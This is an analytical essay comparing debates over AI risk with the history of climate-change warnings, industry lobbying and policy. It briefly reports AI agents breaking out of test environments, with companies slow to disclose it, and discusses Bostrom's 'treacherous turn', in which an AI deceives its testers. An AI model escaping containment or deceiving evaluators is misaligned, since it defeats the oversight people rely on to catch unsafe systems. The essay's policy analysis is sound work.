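In 1965, President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers showed that about half of the carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels stays in the air. But Rahmstorf (2015) points out that the advisers couldn't say how much warming this would cause, and that they asked for better models and more powerful computers. Bennett (1977) reported in *NAS panel is concerned over atmospheric CO2 buildup* that a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences expected as much as 6°C of warming over the next century or two and recommended extensive further study.

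In 1979 Charney's group and JASON, a group of scientists who usually advised the government on defense, each estimated how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet. JASON calculated 2 to 3°C of warming on average and about 10°C at the poles, but thought the uncertainties were too great for "far-reaching actions". Its scientists also wrote that warming would not necessarily improve living conditions everywhere, which suggests that they expected improvement in some places.

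President Jimmy Carter's administration wanted the country to triple its coal use by 1995 to reduce its dependence on foreign oil. In April 1980 his science adviser, Frank Press, read a draft government report on carbon dioxide and complained that it was a "serious disservice to the public" to cause widespread concern about such speculative hazards.

Historians disagree about what scientists wanted at the time. Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued in 2008 that a consensus for action was emerging by 1980. They accused the physicist William Nierenberg, who chaired the Academy's next big assessment, of playing down his colleagues' concerns in the 1983 report. *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) replies that the report expressed the whole committee's view. It finds that scientists increasingly agreed that carbon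 dioxide would cause significant warming, but not on how uncertain this was, how serious it would be or what to do about it.

Nicolas Nierenberg, the reply's lead author, is the chairman's son, and the chairman later co-founded the George C. Marshall Institute with Frederick Seitz. These are good reasons to be careful with his account of the 1983 committee, but his description of the earlier reports is mostly accurate when checked against the reports themselves. JASON did advise against far-reaching action. Charney's group considered only what a given rise in carbon dioxide would do to the climate, and said that nobody could yet adequately predict the consequences for society. The strongest call for urgency came in the foreword to the group's report, where Verner Suomi, who chaired the Academy's Climate Research Board, warned that a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

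This situation is much more like the one AI researchers are in. Informed people agreed that something important was changing but disagreed about how much to worry. Most of the leading scientists in 1979 were asking for more research, and that did not make them deniers. Yet Nicholls (2019), in *The Charney Report*, judges that the group's forecast has proved accurate, so the decades of waiting that followed were harmful. Honest doubt can do as much harm as dishonest doubt if the danger is real. Yampolskiy's argument would be stronger if he made this point, because he wouldn't need to call anyone a denier or claim a consensus.

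Even in 1979, though, climate scientists knew more about their subject than AI researchers know about catastrophic risk today. None of the models that Charney's group reviewed predicted negligible warming, and even the low end of the group's estimate, 1.5°C, was considerable. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from effectively zero to 99 percent. The group also separated the physics from guesses about human behavior. It calculated that carbon dioxide would double by about 2030 if fossil fuel use grew by 4 percent a year, and not until well into the twenty-second century if use stayed constant, but it didn't claim to know which would happen. AI researchers would find it much harder to say what advanced AI would do without guessing how people will build it.

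AI research today may be closer to climate science in 1965, when scientists had measured the rise in carbon dioxide but could not calculate its effects. President Johnson's advisers were right to be concerned. But if later models had predicted only a tenth of a degree of warming, few people would remember the advisers' report or compare AI with it.

### Other warnings

Several other groups of experts gave serious warnings in the second half of the twentieth century, and these turned out very differently.

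| Warning | What happened |
|---|---|
| In 1974 leading biologists warned that recombinant DNA, made by combining genes from different organisms, could create dangerous microbes. | Scientists paused some experiments and drew up safety rules at Asilomar in 1975. The authorities relaxed the rules within a few years, as tests suggested that the danger was much smaller than people had feared. |
| In the 1990s programmers warned that computers which stored years as two digits would mistake 2000 for 1900. | Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Few serious failures followed. |
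| In the late 1960s several scientists predicted famines that would kill hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s. | New crop varieties, irrigation and fertilizer greatly increased harvests. Famines killed many people, but nothing like the number predicted. |

People worried about AI can point out that the biologists' precautions did little to hold back their field. The pause lasted less than a year and covered only certain experiments, and genetic engineering still became a large industry. Skeptics are also right that the fears were mostly unfounded, so this precedent mainly supports precautions that impose little burden and are easy to relax. It also depended on conditions that AI may lack, since the biologists worked mostly in publicly funded laboratories and could run experiments to find out whether an altered microbe was dangerous.

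The year 2000 problem is harder to interpret. We would expect a quiet New Year's Day if the repairs had worked, but also if the problem had never been serious. Countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, had few failures too, and some people concluded from this that the warnings were exaggerated. But those countries also benefited when software companies elsewhere fixed their products. The best evidence came from before the deadline, when programmers set their systems' clocks forward and saw some of the systems fail. If AI never causes a catastrophe, people will have the same trouble deciding whether safety work prevented one, unless they have similarly clear test results from beforehand.

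The famine forecasts are the precedent most favorable to skeptics. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that the deaths would come despite any emergency programs. The population was indeed growing fast and many countries were short of food, but he underestimated how well people would respond, which is the mistake many AI skeptics accuse the other side of making. The alarm also did harm, so it is a precedent for Field's remark about undue alarm. Fear of overpopulation helped justify India's sterilization campaign of the mid-1970s, in which officials sterilized about eight million people in a single year, many of them under pressure.

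Dahlgren finds AI safety and climate change alike because both debates have points of no return, people who expect doom and a shortage of political will, but the debate about famine also had all three. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by someone who has spent a career working on climate change, similarly describes the debates about AI as familiar, but more in form and framing than in content. Such a resemblance doesn't show whether a warning is true, because false warnings can have the same form.

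### What a precedent can establish

The choice of precedent can decide the answer. Suppose someone thinks a warning has a 95 percent chance of being right if it is like the one about climate, and a 5 percent chance if it is like the one about famine. If she is 80 percent sure that AI is like climate, the chance that the warning about AI is right comes to

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.77,$$

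or 77 percent. If she is only 20 percent sure, it comes to 23 percent. Nearly all of the result comes from her opinion about which case AI resembles. To form that opinion sensibly, she would have to find out whether the threat models are sound and whether people are likely to respond in time. Once she knew that, she would hardly need the precedents.

The history of climate policy does show that doubt can do harm, even if it was reasonable when people first expressed it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that waiting for proof is always the safe choice. It also gives skeptics a reason to say what evidence would change their minds, and to consider whether it could arrive too late to be useful.

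Doubt about climate science was harmful because the planet was warming. If it had not been, the same doubt would have saved people a lot of money. The comparison therefore can't show that LeCun is wrong about language models, or that Thorstad is wrong about whether machines will seek power. In 1979, laboratory measurements of carbon dioxide were better evidence about whether the planet would warm than the history of the tobacco industry was.

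## Organized doubt about AI risk, 2018 to 2026

Whether doubt about AI risk serves an industry depends on what companies and their allies have done, much of it in public. In 2018 Seth Baum looked for signs that people were using doubt about superintelligence as a political tool. He found some, but far fewer than for climate change, according to *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, a summary from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which he directs.

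Baum wrote that some AI academics seemed to play down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation and funding. He thought the psychologist Steven Pinker's arguments were poorly informed, and that Pinker perhaps dismissed the danger because it didn't fit his wider story of human progress. He also pointed to Eric Schmidt of Alphabet and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, executives whose skepticism suited their companies. Baum had no direct evidence of anyone's motives, and he noted that skeptics weren't running advertising campaigns.

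Baum thought this could change if AI became profitable and regulation threatened the profits, because companies would then probably cast doubt on the risk. They might succeed more easily than tobacco or oil companies had, because many AI experts work for the industry and nobody can test a superintelligence to settle the matter. But he also thought companies might instead express concern, to look responsible and avoid regulation. The forecast is hard to refute if both doubt and concern can count as evidence of a corporate strategy. The more specific prediction, that companies would pay for campaigns to spread doubt, is easier to check.

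### From SB 1047 to the 2026 midterms

California's SB 1047, proposed by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. In 2024 Meta, Google, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, while Anthropic decided after some amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. LeCun, then at Meta, wrote that rules of this kind were based on an illusion of existential risk.

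Other opponents didn't dispute the danger. OpenAI said that the federal government, rather than a state, should regulate the safety of the most advanced, or "frontier", models. The startup investor Y Combinator warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, although the bill's criminal penalty was for lying to the state under oath. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. One reason he gave, almost the opposite of LeCun's, was that it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

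A larger campaign began in August 2025, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz backed a new super PAC called Leading the Future. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the backers were putting $100 million towards supporting politicians friendly to AI and opposing those they saw as holding the industry back.

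By April 2026 the group claimed to have raised over $140 million across its network, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists filings that show $75.5 million for the main committee by the end of March. Some of the difference may be pledges, or money held by affiliates such as Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors. Citation Needed describes Build American AI as organizing "grassroots" campaigns against stricter rules, and NOTUS reports that Leading the Future gave it $5 million in 2025.

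Leading the Future's main committee got $75 million of its $75.5 million from Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The group is therefore better evidence of what a few very rich people want than of what AI companies want in general.

Unlike the Global Climate Coalition, the campaign also had a rich opponent from inside its own industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a rival network called Public First, which favors tighter regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the money not go to elections. Public First spent over $63 million on the midterms by its own count, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm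 Fight*.

Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and he lost the primary in June. In November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But many of the 41 were in safe seats, so their victories are weak evidence of the group's influence. Brockman had already backed out of giving another $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested.

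Baum was right that money would follow once regulation threatened profits, but less right about the message. In a September statement in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, a Leading the Future strategist talks about leading the world in AI and protecting workers, families and communities. A critic quoted in the same article thinks the group's real aim was to intimidate lawmakers who might regulate AI. A campaign can pursue either goal without persuading anyone that AI is safe.

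If the campaign was also meant to reassure the public, it failed. Two thirds of voters in NBC's Election Day exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. But an industry can block a law without persuading the public, because a bill must pass both houses of Congress and avoid a veto. In December 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

### Overriding state laws

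With no federal AI law, the companies have been concerned mainly with state laws. The first major attempt at preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. Republicans in Congress were trying again by November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states whose AI laws were "onerous".

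The administration also pressured individual states. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a state House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). This is the clearest case in which federal opposition seems to have stopped an AI safety bill, though the bill might have failed anyway.

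The industry's public case for preemption is mostly about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the group's economist assumed. The Global Climate Coalition's 1989 study of power costs is a close precedent, because there too an interested party produced a large estimate that didn't depend on whether the danger was real.

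Congress has since moved towards a compromise. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a bipartisan House draft in June 2026 proposed overriding state laws for three years. More than 200 state lawmakers objected. In July, the draft's two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. In November, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed amending it to preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

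### Officials who dismiss the risk

Trump has expressed the most open doubt. In September 2026 he told a technology conference by phone that fears of an AI takeover were "all a hoax", a word he has also used for climate change. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* also reports that he wanted people to be careful but wouldn't stop an industry. A few days earlier he had said he had no concerns about extinction, according to Constantin's *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (2026).

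David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI until March 2026, has made a more careful case. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), an admiring article on a partisan site, quotes him at length. In May 2025 he called job losses and a superintelligence beyond human control "legitimate things to worry about", but said people were exaggerating them far beyond the evidence. That October he accused Anthropic of using fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. When an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning in September 2026, Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

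Sacks does take some AI risks seriously. He has said his biggest worry is that a company will train a superintelligence to see itself as a new species that is free to reject human instructions. This is very close to claims 2 and 3 of the standard argument.

The administration has also acted with more concern than Trump's words suggest. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models on national security grounds, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). In November the president's AI task force discussed how to get banks and energy companies to report attacks by AI agents.

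This looks a little like the gap between what Exxon's scientists wrote and what its executives told the public, but a person can worry about hacking and foreign access without expecting AI to take over. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) also reports that officials disagreed about reining in AI, so different beliefs may explain the different behavior.

### Companies that warn about their own products

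The largest difference from the climate campaigns is that leading AI companies and their heads have backed warnings about risk and calls for regulation. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Three years later, both companies endorsed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", and OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Sacks says Amodei and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis support a federal body that would test and approve models before release, an idea Sacks opposes.

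OpenAI's record is harder to interpret than Anthropic's. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and called for national rules in 2026, while its president paid for a campaign against strict regulation. OpenAI may want national rules that replace stricter state ones, it may have changed its mind, or the company and its president may disagree. The specific rules OpenAI supports will be better evidence of its position than its support for rules in general.

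James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, thinks such warnings are a strategy for gaining power. He argues in Noema that executives who predict catastrophe make themselves look like the only people able to prevent it, a role that requires huge investments, little regulation and decisions made by very few people. The role also helps justify high valuations, since ordinary measures of a business seem irrelevant if it is building humanity's last invention.

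O'Sullivan's best evidence is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman over concerns about his candor. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company's purpose was always profit. The episode shows that a board with the formal power to restrain OpenAI couldn't use it, but it is weaker evidence that the warnings were insincere, because an employee could believe both that AI is dangerous and that Altman was the best person to manage it.

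Sacks and O'Sullivan both distrust warnings about AI risk, but O'Sullivan thinks they help companies escape regulation, while Sacks thinks they help companies obtain regulation and shut out competitors. LeCun's fear is similar to Sacks's. He told TVW that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control" of AI, because AI will control what information people receive.

The capture theory predicts rules that burden newcomers more than the leading companies. Two recent bills don't fit this prediction well, because a small startup would escape most of their duties. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and Fiefia's bill put its heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million a year. Sacks's objection is stronger against a system that makes every frontier model wait for government approval, because a long wait that a rich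 company would survive could ruin a new one.

Warnings have also created political problems for the companies. NDTV's *AI कंपनियों से अमेरिका परेशान, व्हाइट हाउस ने भेजा 'साइलेंट मैसेज'* reports that White House advisers and lawmakers from both parties have complained to Axios that AI executives' talk of catastrophe is becoming a political liability. Even officials who support AI would like the executives to build their products quietly and safely. This makes it less likely that the warnings are meant to win favors, although companies do sometimes choose strategies that backfire.

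A better reply to the claim that the warnings are marketing is that they are older than the AI companies. In 1951, Turing expected machines to take control, and he had no AI company to promote. Hinton left Google before he began to warn the public. Even if every warning from Altman were marketing, skeptics would still have to answer Turing's and Hinton's arguments.

### Judging intent

Lamb and Mattila reviewed how researchers decide whether someone is deliberately spreading misinformation about climate policy. They treat intent as something people can judge from observable actions and affiliations, unlike motive, which is inside a person's head. Earlier studies mostly relied on interest, behavior and track record. Lamb and Mattila suggest also considering the density and ambiguity of a person's arguments, and the professional context. Since proof of intent is rare, they advise people to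 state how likely it is, and not to use the concept to stifle citizens' real concerns.

The table adapts their questions to AI and applies them to the philosopher David Thorstad and to Leading the Future.

| Criterion | Question | Thorstad | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | Would strict AI rules cost them money? | Not obviously | Yes, its main donors run or invest in AI companies |
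| Behavior | Do they work against regulation, or act inconsistently with what they say? | No sign of it | Yes, it spent $8 million against the author of an AI law |
| Track record | Have they repeatedly opposed concern or regulation? | Yes, in at least three papers | Yes, since August 2025 |
| Density | Do they make many claims in quick succession? | No, he develops a few arguments at length | Unclear, since its statements are short |
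| Ambiguity | Do they leave it unclear whether anyone should act? | Partly, since he mostly criticizes other people's arguments | Partly, since it favors "responsible policies" but is vague about them |
| Professional context | Are they professional communicators? | No, he writes academic papers | Yes, it employs strategists and buys advertisements |

Thorstad is very unlikely to be trying to mislead anyone. He sets out each step of his argument so that readers can check it, and he concedes points to his opponents, including that training often goes wrong. His one clear "yes" shows a weakness in the track record criterion, because anyone who sincerely holds an unpopular view for years will have a record of defending it.

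Leading the Future almost certainly intends to prevent strict regulation, since that is its declared purpose. It is much less certain that the group intends to mislead people about the risk. Its statements rarely discuss the risk, and nobody has published internal documents that contradict them, as researchers did with Exxon. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) repeats The Intercept's finding that the network routed over $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says violates disclosure rules. If the watchdog is right, the group hid how it used its money, but that isn't evidence of what it believes about AI.

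Lamb and Mattila suggest considering how many of the questions are answered "yes". This can exaggerate the case against a campaign, because the answers aren't independent. Suppose each "yes" is twice as likely from someone who means to mislead as from an honest opponent of regulation, and that the two are equally likely before any question is answered. Four independent "yes" answers would raise the probability of intent to mislead to $16/17$, or about 94 percent. But Leading the Future's four "yes" answers come largely from the single fact that it is a well-funded political campaign. If they count as one piece of evidence, the probability is $2/3$, or about 67 percent.

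Public First would also get several "yes" answers if the questions were about exaggerating the risk, because Anthropic might gain from rules that slow its rivals and Public First is a professional campaign too. LeCun falls between Thorstad and the campaigns. He gives scientific reasons for his doubts, but strict rules could have hurt Meta when he worked there and could hurt his startup now.

### Arguments that resemble climate delay

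Several arguments about AI policy resemble those Lamb and colleagues found in climate debates. The most common is that others will build dangerous AI anyway, a version of the free rider excuse. Sacks says China will win if American companies have to wait for approval. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) observes that an administration that treats technological leadership as a national security matter can call any slowdown dangerous.

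The argument that restraint is pointless because rivals will go ahead anyway is in one way stronger for AI than for climate. If Britain cuts its emissions, the planet warms slightly less whatever China does, but if one company refuses to build a dangerous system and a rival builds it six months later, the refusal may have gained only six months. However, the argument assumes that it matters who builds the system first, and being first doesn't help if nobody can control it. People who make the argument therefore need to explain why their version would be safer and how far behind their rivals are.

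The claim that voluntary commitments are enough resembles the climate argument that Lamb and colleagues call "no sticks, just carrots". Trump chose a voluntary arrangement in which developers let US intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release. A reasonable argument for this is that laws become outdated quickly. Fiefia told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He was objecting to a three-year ban on state laws, but his remark applies equally to a detailed statute. The evidence from 2026 is less favorable to voluntary reporting. OpenAI and other companies often waited weeks or months to disclose that their agents had broken out of test environments, and sometimes did so only after outside researchers had found out. Someone who still prefers voluntary commitments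 may be wrong but sincere.

Industry groups also argue that states should wait for a single national standard. This argument can become what Lamb and colleagues call policy perfectionism if its supporters oppose every actual proposal for a national law. But the problem they describe is real. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group behind the $600 billion estimate, gave the panel the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so.

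Offering someone a strict national standard is one way to tell whether they want a national standard or none at all. Congress may soon do that. Democrats won both houses in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. If the companies that asked for national rules support a bill like this in 2027, that will be good evidence that they meant it. Companies that oppose it may have honest objections to its details, so the alternatives they propose will be worth reading closely.

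## Which lessons from climate policy carry over

Climate policy may hold lessons for AI even if AI skeptics are nothing like climate deniers. People have proposed at least five: acting without waiting for certainty, telling the public what experts agree on, fighting misinformation, setting up an international body to assess the evidence, and requiring developers to show that their products are safe. Some of these work only when scientists know the answer, as they now do about the cause of warming but not about the risks of AI.

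### Acting before the evidence is in

Whether it is a mistake to wait for proof depends on how likely the harm is to come first. Let $p$ be the chance that the risk is real, $C$ the loss if it is, $r$ the share of that loss a precaution would prevent, and $K$ what the precaution costs. If the risk is real, let $q$ be the chance that the harm comes before convincing evidence does. Suppose also that the precaution works just as well later, provided the harm hasn't happened yet. Acting now is then better when

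$$p \times q \times r \times C > K\,(1 - p(1-q)).$$

The left side is the expected loss that only early action prevents. The right side is the expected saving from waiting, since someone who waits pays $K$ only if the risk is real and the evidence arrives in time. Suppose the risk has a 5 percent chance of being real, the loss would be 1,000, and a precaution costing 10 would prevent half of that loss.

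| Chance that harm comes before evidence | Loss only early action prevents | Expected saving from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 9.55 | Wait |
| 50% | 12.5 | 9.75 | Act now |

The choice switches at about 39 percent. People are equally unsure in both rows whether the risk is real, so their uncertainty can't be what justifies waiting.

Skeptics can dispute every number. Someone who puts the risk below 2 percent should reject this precaution even if the evidence is certain to come too late, and the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38 percent is well below that. Someone who thinks safety research is futile today disputes $r$. If the precaution prevented only a tenth of the loss, its expected benefit would be at most 5, half its cost. $K$ would also be much larger if the precaution delayed useful medicines. In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018),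 Baum points out that a well-designed superintelligence could prevent other catastrophes, so a precaution that stopped people from building one might even increase the total loss.

The assumption that later action works equally well understates the benefit of acting early on climate, because carbon dioxide accumulates. If late action prevented only 30 percent of the loss instead of 50, that benefit would be $50 \times (0.5 - 0.9 \times 0.3) = 11.5$ in the first row, and acting now would be the better choice there too. For AI, the assumption may overstate the benefit of acting early, because researchers may learn how to make advanced systems safe only once they can study some. If late action prevented 80 percent of the loss, the benefit in the second row would fall to 5 and waiting would be the better choice.

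Climate policy shows that uncertainty alone is an incomplete argument for delaying action on AI, though it doesn't show that early action is right. Anyone who wants to wait also has to explain why the warning will probably come in time, or why early precautions would achieve too little to be worth taking.

### Telling people what experts agree on

Many people don't know how strongly climate scientists agree, so campaigners tell them that 97 percent of climate scientists think humans are causing climate change. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested this message on 10,527 people. Before reading it, participants underestimated the level of agreement by 12 percentage points on average.

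The message corrected much of this mistake. It raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, so a typical person who read it gave a higher estimate than about 68 percent of those who didn't. Readers' own belief that humans cause climate change rose by only 0.10 standard deviations, which put a typical reader above about 54 percent of the comparison group. Većkalov and colleagues found weak evidence that the message had no direct effect on support for public action. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, which combines 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines, also finds that a single message raises people's estimates of scientific agreement.

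A small effect can still be worthwhile when a message costs almost nothing and reaches millions of people. But this kind of message requires a consensus. Većkalov and colleagues also tested a longer version, adding that 88 percent of surveyed IPCC authors consider climate change a crisis. The addition had no further effect on beliefs, worry or support for action, possibly because participants' guesses were already close to 88 percent. Većkalov and colleagues also suggest that 88 percent may be too low to persuade people. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, found that even modest dissent among scientists reduced support.

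No comparable figure for AI reaches 88 percent. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 70 percent of researchers wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, and 58 percent saw at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, tested how hearing a similar figure affects people's beliefs. They told some New Zealand psychology students that 63 percent of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change. The students' average estimate of that share fell from 79 to 67 percent, but they believed in climate change as much as students who had read no message. Most of them had probably already made up their minds. People who have thought less about AI might be easier to sway.

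Kerr and Wilson also told students that 97 percent of food scientists consider genetically modified food safe to eat, which raised belief in its safety from 4.0 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale. They chose 97 percent to match the climate message and acknowledge that the true figure, which nobody had measured, was probably different. An invented figure can therefore persuade people too. AI companies could use the same method, since *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* reports two experiments in which messages about scientific agreement indirectly increased support for AI research.

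People who want to inform the public about AI can instead report the disagreement among researchers, including how many see a serious risk and how many don't. This may win less support for a policy, but it is accurate, and they won't have to retract it if researchers' opinions change.

### Preventing and correcting misinformation

Baum draws mostly on research about climate and health to suggest how people could counter misinformation about superintelligence. He lists five ways to prevent it: educating prominent people, damaging the reputations of those who spread it, mobilizing against companies that spread it, steering the media towards constructive debates, and passing laws. For misinformation that has already spread, he suggests building expert consensus, addressing people's motives for believing it, warning them in advance about false claims they may hear, and explaining in detail why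 those claims are wrong.

Deciding what counts as misinformation is difficult. Baum includes both claims that are clearly false and claims that people will later discover to be false. His example of the first kind is Steven Pinker's statement in 2018 that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build AGI. A survey had found 45 such projects, and Pinker's own university had one. Baum's example of the second kind is a dispute between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who both expect superintelligence. Bostrom fears a "treacherous turn", in which an AI learns to deceive its testers before they realize it is unsafe. Goertzel expects a "sordid stumble", in which an AI reveals that it is unsafe before it is clever enough to deceive anyone. They can't both be right about the same system, so by Baum's definition one of them is spreading misinformation, but nobody knows which.

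Baum says that claims of the second kind require more careful analysis, and he avoids taking sides on them. His methods are much better suited to the first kind. For example, he cites an experiment in which randomly chosen state legislators became less likely to make false statements after Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler warned them that fact-checkers could damage their reputations. A fact-checker could have corrected Pinker, but could not rate the claim that a superintelligence would accept being switched off.

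Some evidence also supports pressure from employees. Baum cites the protest that led Google to end its work on a Pentagon AI project in 2018. OpenAI's president has since dropped a $25 million political donation after employees objected. Baum expects less from the law. The US government's case against the tobacco companies for deceiving the public ran from 1999 to 2009, decades after scientists linked smoking to cancer.

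The advice about the media doesn't carry over well. Baum suggests that reporters who want two sides should cover open questions, such as how much governments should regulate AI. This is sensible for climate, because the cause of warming is no longer an open question and balanced coverage of it misled people. But AI researchers still disagree about whether the danger is real. Balanced coverage reflects that disagreement fairly well, and a reporter who moved straight on to regulation would leave it out.

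Baum would address motives on both sides. He would tell AI researchers that their work is impressive before explaining why superintelligence is worth considering, and tell worried people that extreme risks matter before explaining why this one may be smaller than they think. He also suggests that, if superintelligence is possible, funding and conference slots could make AI researchers more comfortable saying so. This is riskier, because if funders reward researchers for a conclusion, their agreement becomes weaker evidence that it is true.

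Warning people in advance about misleading claims, which psychologists call inoculation, has worked in climate experiments. Kerr and Wilson note that such warnings can stop false claims from canceling the effect of a consensus message. In a 2017 experiment with about 2,000 Americans, Sander van der Linden and colleagues found that the 97 percent message raised estimates of agreement by about 20 points. The gain disappeared when people also saw a misleading petition against the consensus. A short warning that some groups try to mislead the public preserved about a third of the gain, and a detailed explanation of what was wrong with the petition preserved about two thirds.

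People could use inoculation honestly against factual errors about AI on both sides, such as the claim that the typical researcher thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone. Inoculation is more dangerous when the truth is unknown, because it can make people resist a claim that later turns out to be right. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalyzed studies of games that inoculate players against fake news and found that the games mostly made players more suspicious of all news, including true stories.

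One of Baum's warnings now looks mistaken. He advised people to avoid saying "X is false", because this can strengthen belief in X. But Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter had already looked for this effect on 52 political issues, with more than 10,000 participants, and hadn't found it. People can usually correct a false claim about AI directly.

### An IPCC for AI

AI already has something like the IPCC. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, grew out of the British government's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park.

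| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Assess research on climate change, its effects and possible responses, without prescribing policy | Assess evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage them, without recommending policy |
| Authorship | Hundreds of volunteer scientists, whom governments and other organizations nominate | A writing team and advisers, 96 experts in all for the January 2025 edition, with a panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD |
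| Dissent | Authors rate the evidence and agreement behind their main findings, and governments approve the summary line by line | Authors describe disagreements in the text, and governments' nominees comment but don't control the content |

Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to disown the IPCC's findings later, but it lets governments remove what they dislike. In 2014 they cut charts showing emissions by groups of richer and poorer countries from a summary. Approval and repeated review are also slow, and a full round of IPCC reports takes five to seven years. An assessment of AI that took that long would be out of date by the time it was published, so the AI report's shorter schedule and independent authors suit the subject better.

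The IPCC's way of expressing uncertainty is more worth copying. It rates the strength of the evidence and the level of expert agreement separately. The 2025 International AI Safety Report says that some experts consider a loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm would be severe. This summary is honest, but it omits how many experts hold each view and what evidence they rely on. A rating such as "limited evidence, low agreement" would help, as would a section in which dissenters give their own reasons.

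Skeptics may distrust a report whose chair has warned publicly about catastrophe, though its senior advisers in 2025 included Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to be a normal technology. Yampolskiy goes further and proposes that juries of scientists from outside the field judge the evidence for particular claims. These scientists would have less of a stake in the answer but would need a lot of help to understand the evidence.

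Neither arrangement can create a consensus. The IPCC could report agreement because decades of measurements had produced it, and even then many governments accepted its findings but cut emissions slowly. An assessment body for AI can help governments mainly by identifying which disagreements are about facts that researchers could investigate.

### Who has to prove what

For decades, people who wanted to limit emissions had to prove that fossil fuels did harm, while companies went on selling them. Yampolskiy wants AI developers to bear the burden of proof instead, by showing that a system is safe however people use it and for as long as it operates. Developers know the most about their systems, profit from them and can decide not to release them, while other people would suffer most of the harm.

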